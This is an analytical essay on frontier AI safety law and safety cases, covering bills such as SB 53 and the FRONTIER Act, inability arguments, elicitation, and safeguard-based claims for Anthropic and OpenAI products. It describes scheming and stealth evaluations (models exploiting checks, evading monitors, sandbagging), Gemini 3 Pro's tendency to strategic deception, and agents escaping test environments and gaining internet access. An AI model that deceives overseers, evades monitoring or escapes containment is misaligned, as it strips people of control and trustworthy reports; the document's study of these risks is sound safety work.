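In September 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a group of senators was discussing a different approach, a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe products. Under the bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, mentioned biological and nuclear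 threats. Under another idea, reported in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company could provide that proof and still release a dangerous model, because reasonable steps sometimes fail.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September and that Cruz expected no committee action before the November election. Other bills have since overtaken those talks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals on 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require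 approval before every release of an advanced model, and SAFE would require models to meet government safety standards.

### What the definitions leave open

None of these laws and proposals limits the context of use, so a developer has to consider any user and any purpose it can foresee. The table compares the other parts of their definitions.

| Law or proposal | Harm and size | Causes | Model's part in the harm | Likelihood | Comparison with a world without the model |
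|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, unsupervised crimes, anything comparably grave | Causes or "materially enables" it | "Unreasonable" risk | Ignores information available from sources other than the largest models |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | "Materially contributes" | "Foreseeable and material" risk | Ignores information available from sources other than foundation models |
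| EU AI Act and Code | Significant impact, with no figure | Four named risks, plus any the developer finds | Risk must be specific to advanced capabilities | Developer sets the acceptable level | None in the definition |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus cyber weapons | "Materially contributes" | Benefits must outweigh the risk | As in SB 53, and weapons help must not be publicly available |
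| Anthropic's draft, from press reports | About the same as SB 53 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Not known | "Imminent" risk | Not known |
| Senate draft, from press reports | "Catastrophic", with no known figure | Biological and nuclear threats mentioned | Not known | Developer must take reasonable precautions | Not known |

Tegmark said that outcomes such as a terrorist's biological weapon are very easy to define. The table mostly supports him, but the model's part in those outcomes is much harder to define. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to solve a problem with a cell culture, gets advice from a former colleague, buys DNA from a supplier that doesn't check its orders, and kills sixty people. The model helped, but the phrase "materially contribute" gives a court little guidance on how much help is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the earlier version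 of the RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, which is a narrower test. Under the amended act, a developer can argue that another person or factor was responsible.

The supplier in this example also affects how dangerous the model is. Ball, who worked on rules for screening DNA orders while in government, prefers controls at physical bottlenecks such as DNA suppliers to rules for models. If every supplier screened its orders well, an unchanged model would be less likely to contribute to an attack. Naming the catastrophe therefore does not make safety intrinsic to the model. A developer's estimate of the risk still has to include assumptions about DNA suppliers, the police and hospitals.

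Definitions that compare the world with and without a model also differ on whether the baseline includes other models. California's rule excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. A developer whose model explains how to make a nerve agent therefore can't use a rival's earlier model as an excuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's marginal risk includes existing models in the baseline, so the second release might add almost no risk. Marginal risk better measures what one more release would change, but California's rule stops developers from using each dangerous release to justify the next.

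The July version of the FRONTIER Act seems to use both baselines. One clause repeats California's exclusion, but another covers only weapons help that is "not publicly available". Help from a rival's public model arguably counts as publicly available.

These texts differ most from the rule for reactors in how they treat probability. Words such as "material", "unreasonable" and "imminent" rule out trivial risks, but two careful judges could apply them to the same estimate and disagree. No text in the table gives a numerical probability, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act does specify what to weigh.

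### Harms that nobody listed

Tegmark himself gave a good reason to distrust a fixed list. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused babies to be born with missing or malformed limbs. He said that banning only medicines with that effect would be a poor response, because the next medicine might damage the kidneys. Drug companies therefore have to run trials, measure all the side effects people might not want, and let independent experts compare them with the benefits.

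This is hard to combine with Tegmark's advice to ban named outcomes. A rule that covers only biological weapons and coups would miss other harms, just as a rule that covers only limbs would. But if a company must measure every effect that people might mind, Ball can again ask what the company would have to show for a system that does almost anything. Drug trials avoid this problem because a drug has a dose, a disease and a group of patients. The regulator approves the drug for a particular use, and the critics think AI should be approved the same way.

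To address unforeseen harms, SB 1047 included a clause covering any harm of comparable gravity, and the EU's Code requires developers to search for further risks. SB 53 has neither provision. California's Department of Technology must review parts of SB 53 every year, but the review concerns which models and developers the law covers, not what counts as a catastrophe.

Legislators could also keep the threshold for harm without listing causes. If a model gave a water company bad advice about chemicals and 60 people died, this would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade control. A rule against any incident that kills more than 50 people would cover it. But evaluators cannot test a model for every possible way of killing that many people, whereas they can at least test whether it helps with pathogens.

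A court that assesses a disaster afterwards does not have this problem, since it knows what went wrong. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced models when those models cause catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless. But when Ball defended ordinary liability in the debate, Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball agreed that lawsuits do not help in that case, and that they work badly whenever the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Liability can therefore cover some unforeseen disasters, but the largest ones still have to be named in advance.

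### Smaller harms

A threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal, so TechSpot was a little unfair to joke that under Anthropic's draft, $999 million of damage and 49 deaths "isn't really a problem". Ball pointed out that people already sue AI companies over physical harm from chatbots. A catastrophe rule can leave such cases to other laws, much as a limit on nuclear meltdowns leaves a worker's fall from a ladder to workplace safety rules.

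The objection is stronger when small harms add up. If criminals use a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the victims lose $2 billion, but no single incident comes near California's threshold. A federal draft from June 2026 left out the words "single incident", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it might have counted the total. Without those words, a developer has to decide which harms to add together and over what period.

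Small incidents can also warn of larger ones. Nobody is known to have died when OpenAI's agents escaped from a benchmark and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, although in some circumstances a model deceiving its developer is reportable too. The July version of the FRONTIER Act makes any loss of control reportable. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of that bill's four triggers for a report require no harm, but complains that the government could "still only act on large events".

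Unclear wording also weakens reporting rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's duty to report depends on a single definition of uncertain scope. It suggests that this uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

People may also misunderstand what a narrow rule covers. A company that has shown only that its model is unlikely to kill 50 people might advertise it as "certified safe", and parents might think this means the model is suitable for a lonely teenager. The remedy is for anyone who states the result to name the harm it covers.

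### Political pressure on the list

Ball expected job losses to end up on the list because established industries would use the regulator to hold back technology that threatened them. The state laws have mostly been narrowed instead. An earlier version of SB 53, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the casualty threshold at 100 people. Lowering it to 50 widened the law, but other changes narrowed it. According to a later analysis by the committee (2025), legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, exempted publicly accessible information and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer, all to address opponents' concerns. New York then dropped its ban on releases. California's three causes have since reappeared in the FRONTIER Act and, in a shorter form, in Anthropic's draft.

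This is only weak evidence against Ball, because the state laws mostly require disclosure. An industry that wanted to stop a competitor would gain little by adding job losses to a list of topics for a report, and much more from a regulator that could refuse a licence, as under the MONITOR Act. None of the American definitions in the table mentions employment, but a regulator could perhaps stretch the EU's phrase "society as a whole" to include it.

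The stronger federal bills already regulate more than named outcomes. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act would let a federal body limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. These rules may well prevent catastrophes, but a model could break them without harming anyone. Legislators who propose such rules need to argue that rapid progress or weak oversight makes the named harms more likely.

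### Who sets the thresholds

In Tegmark's proposal, society names the harm and independent experts decide whether the risk is low enough. Under SB 53, the state defines a catastrophe, but each large developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and describes in its own framework how it will respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every company policy METR examined in 2024 already used capability thresholds.

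A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore obey SB 53 while accepting a risk that most people would reject, as long as it was open about doing so. In a letter to Senate leaders that the Future of Life Institute also signed, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies.

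Self-set thresholds have some value. They publicly commit a company to a claim that outsiders can check, and New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its own framework. Companies also know more about their models than any regulator does. Ball thinks good standards come from experience and expects them to develop over a decade or more. Tegmark replied that this could be too late for a technology where one mistake is too many. Even under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would not apply for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

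## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability in any use

A developer does not have to check each foreseeable use of its model for a particular harm if the model lacks an ability that the harm requires. A model that knows no chemistry cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot bring about a particular harm in any realistic context of use. In the notation R(m, c) < t, the risk R stays below the tolerated level t in every realistic context c because of the model m itself. The exemption in the early version of SB 1047 depended on such a claim.

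Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hidden purposes does not apply here, because if a model can't help an attacker, it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise one. But a developer can claim that a model is unable to help with a harm only if that harm takes knowledge or skill beyond what the model's ordinary work requires, so the claim can't be made about phishing. Developing a biological weapon takes much rarer knowledge, and a model can be useful in most offices without it.

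### Inability among other arguments for safety

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could give for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds.

- Inability: the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: they might be able to cause one, but measures such as monitoring prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: they could cause one, but they consistently behave as intended.
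- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge them to be safe.

Arguments from control and trustworthiness require the developer to keep the weights secure, because a thief could run the model without the monitoring or train the good behaviour out of it. An inability argument should hold even if the developer publishes the weights and users remove every restriction. It is therefore the only one of the four arguments that is about the network itself, regardless of how it is used.

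Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first and move down the list as their systems became more powerful. They rated inability arguments as practical and potentially very strong, but weak in "scalability", meaning they stop working for very capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, could probably also do some of the dangerous things testers check for, such as earning enough money online to pay for copies of itself.

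### From a harm to a verdict

That last danger can serve to show how the argument runs.

1. A red team works out how a model, or somebody using it, could cause the harm if nothing restrained it. Here, the model earns money on the internet and copies itself until it controls substantial resources.
2. The team identifies an ability that this pathway requires. A model that can't open accounts and do paid work online can't finance its own copies.
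3. The team designs a harmless test of the ability, called a proxy task. One of Clymer and colleagues' examples is to give the model a browser and have it set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.
4. Testers do what they can to make the model pass. This effort is elicitation.
5. They also try easier versions of the task, to see how far the model is from passing the real one. The distance is the margin of safety.
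6. If the model fails by a wide enough margin, and the red team has not overlooked an easier pathway, the developer concludes that the model can't cause the harm.

A test of this kind is much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a single pass is enough to show the ability, while a failure may be the tester's fault. Clymer and colleagues note that careful prompting sometimes improves a language model's performance a great deal, and that an advanced model might hide what it can do. They therefore want testers to fine-tune the model on examples of people doing the task. Failure after that is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful behaviour that the model has already tried.

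Even fine-tuning can miss an ability. The examples may be too few or too alike, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, or the model may be able to do the task only by a method that the examples don't show. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues admitted that nobody understood well when fine-tuning reveals what a model can do. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) argued that they had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but said it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of those abilities.

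How hard testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability depends on who else might try. Google DeepMind accepts in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that outsiders may put in far more effort than its own testers do, so its tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google and can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work.

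Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" as the minimum abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable pathways. If a model reaches neither these levels nor a lower set for less severe harm, the company considers the risk acceptable on the basis of this inability, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to such harm. To provide a margin, the company sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level, which should trigger an alert before a model could reach that level between assessments.

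### Google DeepMind's case on scheming

The most carefully argued public example concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by scheming. They considered three pathways, in which a model used internally sabotages the company's code, research or decisions.

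They held that a scheming model needs two abilities. One is situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of its own deployment. The other is stealth, the ability to get around oversight. In outline, the argument is:

- Severe harm requires both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled people.
- The model lacks at least one of them.
- So the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

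The requirement for so much stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed.

Phuong and colleagues tested awareness with eleven tasks and stealth with five. In an awareness task called Max Tokens, a settings file severely limits how much the model can write at a time, but the job needs a longer answer. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing the file. In a stealth task called Strategic Rule Breaking, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by ignoring the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so a model scores best by working out how the checks operate and exploiting them. Other stealth tasks require the model to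 cover its tracks or to word forbidden content so that a monitor doesn't detect it.

Google DeepMind later used the same tests on a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved three of eleven awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks, based on 50 attempts. These results were broadly similar to those of the 2.5 models.

These scores mattered because outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind agreed that users might occasionally encounter this, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. The company was relying on the model's weakness in these skills to contain a known bad tendency, though it called this way of assessing misalignment exploratory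 and set no explicit rule for accepting the risk.

Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning is one reason to treat its scores with caution. In an awareness task with a faulty calculator, the model noticed that the tool's arithmetic might be broken. It then reasoned that in "these environments" one usually sticks to the tool provided, because the answers might be checked against the tool's odd results. A model that fails an awareness task for this reason has understood its situation fairly well. Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance to avoid being flagged as dangerous, and found none. But a model can also score below its ability because it wrongly guesses what a test requires.

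### What the outside reviewers found

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the 2025 argument as engineers would examine a safety case for an aircraft or a car. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They praised the argument for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, but they could not tell exactly what it was about.

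The argument didn't specify whether the system being assessed was the bare network or the network with its tools, memory and guardrails. The environment was "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. "Severe harm" was also undefined, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A complete safety claim needs to specify all three, and the argument left them open even though its topic was deliberately narrow.

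Barrett and colleagues also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses of about $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, not concealment.

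The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples weaken the argument less than they seem to, because both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that ordinary oversight can fail to prevent severe harm. A scheming model with the right access could make one bad change that looked like an honest mistake. This would take some stealth, but perhaps not the skill of the best human saboteur.

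The tests were also narrower than one would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks depend on the model realizing that it can't finish the job without changing a settings file, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tasks really informative. They concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably do what these tasks measure, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in actual use.

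Phuong and colleagues had listed several of these problems themselves. They said that the tasks might be too hard or too specific, that they had few human scores to compare with, and that an AI might act too fast for its overseers or face weaker oversight than an employee does. The last admission is the most serious for an inability claim, because the required level of stealth was high only if oversight was good. With weak oversight, a clumsy model could do the same damage. The reviewers noticed that this made the case partly a control argument, so its conclusion applied only to a model under a certain kind of supervision, not to the model in any use.

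### Inconsistent models

By April 2026, Google DeepMind's framework had a separate level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when, without additional measures, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then assess the risk periodically, taking into account the model's propensities and the defences around it. Google DeepMind names no deciding test or score, so outsiders can't tell from published results whether a model has reached the level.

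Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved on its tests of AI research and misalignment, with some impressive results, but judged the model too inconsistent. Google gave few details.

A model that usually fails at a task may still be able to do it. If it succeeds in 2% of attempts, it has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Whether that is dangerous depends on the consequences of failure. A scheming model may get only one chance, because a failed first attempt could alert people, but somebody who wants a working piece of malicious code can throw away the failures. For its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind sensibly counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds once, and it gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts.

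### What "any use" takes for granted

Nobody can test a model in every realistic context, so a claim that it lacks an ability always depends on assumptions about how people will use it later, most obviously about which tools they will give it. In its cybersecurity tests, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool, better ways to read files and more steps than earlier models had, and warned that the scores were therefore not strictly comparable. The tests measured what the model could do with that setup, but a customer may have a better one.

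The system around a model can also supply an ability the model lacks. Barrett and colleagues point out that instructions and documents may give a model information about its deployment, so it doesn't have to discover this itself. Software that breaks a job into many innocent-looking steps may provide some of the stealth. Testing the network alone would not detect either kind of help.

Further training raises a similar problem. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that is unable to help anyone develop a biological weapon when it is released, but then learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A developer that keeps the weights private can retest the model and withdraw it if necessary. Once it publishes them, its claim must cover everything that anyone might train the model to do. Two developers with identical networks and test results may therefore be in different positions,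 because only the one that kept its weights private can still correct a mistake.

People can also combine models. A language model that can't predict a protein's structure can pass the question to a specialised model that can, so testing each model alone may understate what they can do together. The same can be true of several copies of one model. Barrett and colleagues describe a company in which each copy has limited network access, but together the copies have almost as much access as an administrator.

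Testers cannot use elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet, so the only protection is a wide margin between a model's test results and the dangerous level. Clymer and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which substantially increased what language models could do by having them reason step by step before answering. They considered GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even in that case they found it hard to rule out that later techniques could make a model dangerous. If a model has already nearly passed a test for a dangerous ability, the claim that it lacks the ability may hold only until someone finds a better elicitation method.

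Finally, an ability may stop being necessary. Suppose a model can explain a laboratory procedure, but a novice would still fail because the work takes manual skill. If a company starts carrying out such procedures for anyone who places an order, the novice no longer needs that skill, and the claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability may no longer be true.

A developer can deal with most of this by stating its assumptions. It might claim that no group with less than a certain budget could use the model to cause the harm within the next six months, given today's known tools and training methods and a stated allowance for better ones. This claim is much narrower than "in any use", but it still covers far more than one product, and a hospital and a games company could both rely on it. Google DeepMind already limits its biology level to "low to medium resourced actors", which excludes a government's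 weapons programme.

### Trials with people

In most tests of dangerous ability, a model answers questions. These tests can't show whether a person with the answers could do the practical work, which often depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Google DeepMind calls the gap between such tests and actual risk an open question. Trials with people address this gap directly by comparing a group given a model with a group that has only the internet.

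In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The two groups started with similarly little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale that covered skills such as pipetting and cell culture, so a difference in experience is unlikely to have hidden an effect of the models.

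*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is better evidence about bench work than any written exam, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that information is not the main obstacle for a would-be terrorist. But a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate effect. If 20% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect a significant difference less than a third of the time. The trial also measured only what its participants got out of the models, and a skilled user might get more. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

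Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology questions and coding tasks, and compared those who had language models with those who had ordinary internet access. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. On one coding task about DNA fragments, the average score was 0.778 with a model and 0.167 without. The only exception was a set of long virology questions, on which the two groups did about equally well.

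The two findings are compatible, since a model can write code for a user but can't do the lab work. They suggest that, at least in 2025, a claim that a model can't help with biological weapons depended as much on the user's lack of skill as on the model's. Outside testers told Google DeepMind that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained people but gave less trained people little help and sometimes hindered them. A trial with novices therefore can't support a claim that also covers microbiologists who intend harm.

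### Where the claims have lapsed

Developers now distinguish thresholds for different degrees of danger, and the leading models have passed some of them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Anthropic can therefore still claim that its best model cannot help create novel weapons, but no longer that it cannot help with existing ones. Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

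A claim can lapse before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. When the evidence is not good enough to exclude a critical level of ability, Google DeepMind says it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached that level, and takes the same precautions as if it had. It did this at first for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis persuaded the company that the model was below that level.

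Such verdicts can mislead if they are read as measurements of a model's ability. Deep Think had at least set off the alert for that level. The company then revised its framework to focus on the additional harm to expect in the world. Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert under the new version, although it did significantly better on one of the biology benchmarks. The revised standard may well be better, since a benchmark score is a poor guide to harm. But anyone who compared the two verdicts without knowing about the change would conclude that the newer model was less capable.

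In cybersecurity, the margin had disappeared by November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google DeepMind's test, which was enough to trigger the alert. It solved none of the 13 challenges end to end in a harder second version, and the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Eight months later, the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's agents could attack a real company, though it doesn't prove that they could have shut down a power grid.

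Clymer and colleagues predicted that inability arguments would eventually stop holding. This is partly because of commercial demand. Barrett and colleagues observe that developers are working to give their models situational awareness, planning and an understanding of other people's beliefs because customers want agents that can work alone. Phuong and colleagues expected their own inability case to hold for only about four months of successor models. A developer whose inability claim no longer holds can still argue that its safeguards prevent misuse of the ability, but that is a claim about an AI system rather than the model alone. Inability claims remain most convincing for small models, older models, and harms still well beyond what the best models can do.

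## Claims about a model together with its safeguards

A model that can help with a cyberattack can still be part of a product that almost never does. Its developer can train it to refuse, filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, or limit who gets access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also counts limits on the model's capabilities and measures taken in the wider world as safeguards.

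A developer that relies on such safeguards claims that R(m, s, c) < t for every context c in a declared class, where s stands for the safeguards. This is no longer an inability claim. The class can't include contexts in which somebody runs a stolen copy without the safeguards, so the developer again has to state conditions of use.

### One model, two products

The clearest current example is a pair of products that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is that Mythos has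 more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results for the previous version, calls the products two "configurations" of one model.

Some findings apply to both products because they share a network. One is Anthropic's judgement that the model has not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz quotes an account of an exercise behind that judgement, in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant practical problems, which Anthropic thought might be due to the product and its tools rather than the model's ability. The test therefore measured the network together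 with the product, and the same network might have scored higher in a better product.

Beyond these shared findings, Anthropic needs a separate claim for each product.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone | Organisations that Anthropic has approved |
| Safeguards in biology and cybersecurity | Strict | More permissive |
| What the claim mainly depends on | The safeguards work against people Anthropic knows nothing about | Anthropic approves the right organisations, and they control who uses their access |
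| What would undermine it | The safeguards turn out to be weaker than Anthropic thought | Access reaches somebody Anthropic would not have approved |

Neither claim implies the other. In an invented example, one in 1,000 requests from the public seeks help with an attack, and a product's safeguards stop 99% of those. One request in 100,000 therefore gets harmful help. A second product with no safeguards would have the same rate if only one in 100,000 requests from its approved users were malicious. But if the developer opened the second product to the public, its rate would rise a hundredfold, even though the network was the same.

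The conditions also have to cover monitoring. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A company that keeps no records can hardly investigate misuse that its filters missed. If Anthropic's claim relies on such investigations, it does not cover a customer exempt from data retention.

Fable 5 also sent a wide range of biology questions to the older model Opus 4.8, a range Mowshowitz considered "sometimes comically" wide. For those questions, a claim about the Fable 5 product was largely a claim about Opus 4.8.

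This caution hinders honest biologists, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because the model can't distinguish them from attackers. Approving users in advance partly solves the problem, because Anthropic then knows something about them before they send a request. It can also relax some safeguards while keeping others. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* described a plan to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. That would need a third claim about the same network, for users who work in biology and have little reason to look for software flaws.

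When a safety claim covers a model together with its safeguards, the developer may have to repair the safeguards to keep the claim true. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the two models returned in July 2026 after US export controls, and Fable 5 had an additional filter that blocked the technique that had led to the controls in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one technique, so it is not an estimate of how often Fable 5 helps attackers.

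### Separate decisions for research, staff and the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's path from training to release into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what OpenAI relies on at each stage.

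- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm.
- When staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on the model's own behaviour, on filters and on monitoring. It tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions.
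- After release, the users are far more numerous and varied, and some of them intend harm. OpenAI adds tests by outsiders before release and investigations of suspicious users afterwards. It also keeps some advanced abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences for users it has vetted.

A model can therefore be acceptable at one stage but not the next. For instance, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

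Some safeguards are required during development because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026, as it announced in *Path to Astra*. The company's description of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities includes the condition "with the right tools and access", so even this judgement about capability makes assumptions about the model's environment.

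Developers can also specify the context best during training, because the model runs on the company's own computers, on tasks the company chose. This suits a traditional safety case, which needs a definite setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It expects that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

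An incident on 20 September 2026, in which a research model gained limited internet access during training, shows how precise such a document would have to be. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but that wouldn't help much if people again took two hours to give the order. The work now also pauses automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which may be the more relevant change.

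OpenAI does not claim that its isolation is unbreakable, and others have challenged how well it works. On the day OpenAI published its account, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards.

These safeguards are expensive to run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing load during development at 20%. A claim that depends on monitoring is true only while the company keeps paying for the monitoring.

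How well safeguards work still depends partly on the model itself. OpenAI tests how easy a model is to monitor, and a model that writes down its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Two models that misbehave equally often could therefore pose different risks when used with the same monitor.

### What OpenAI commits itself to showing

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company decides whether the risk from a model is acceptable. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. The framework covers the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice and uses California's thresholds for deaths and financial losses.

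OpenAI first assigns the model a capability tier for each risk, where it can. It then chooses safeguards to suit the capability and the "release and distribution strategy", and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. OpenAI gives no number for an acceptable risk. It uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a new tier.

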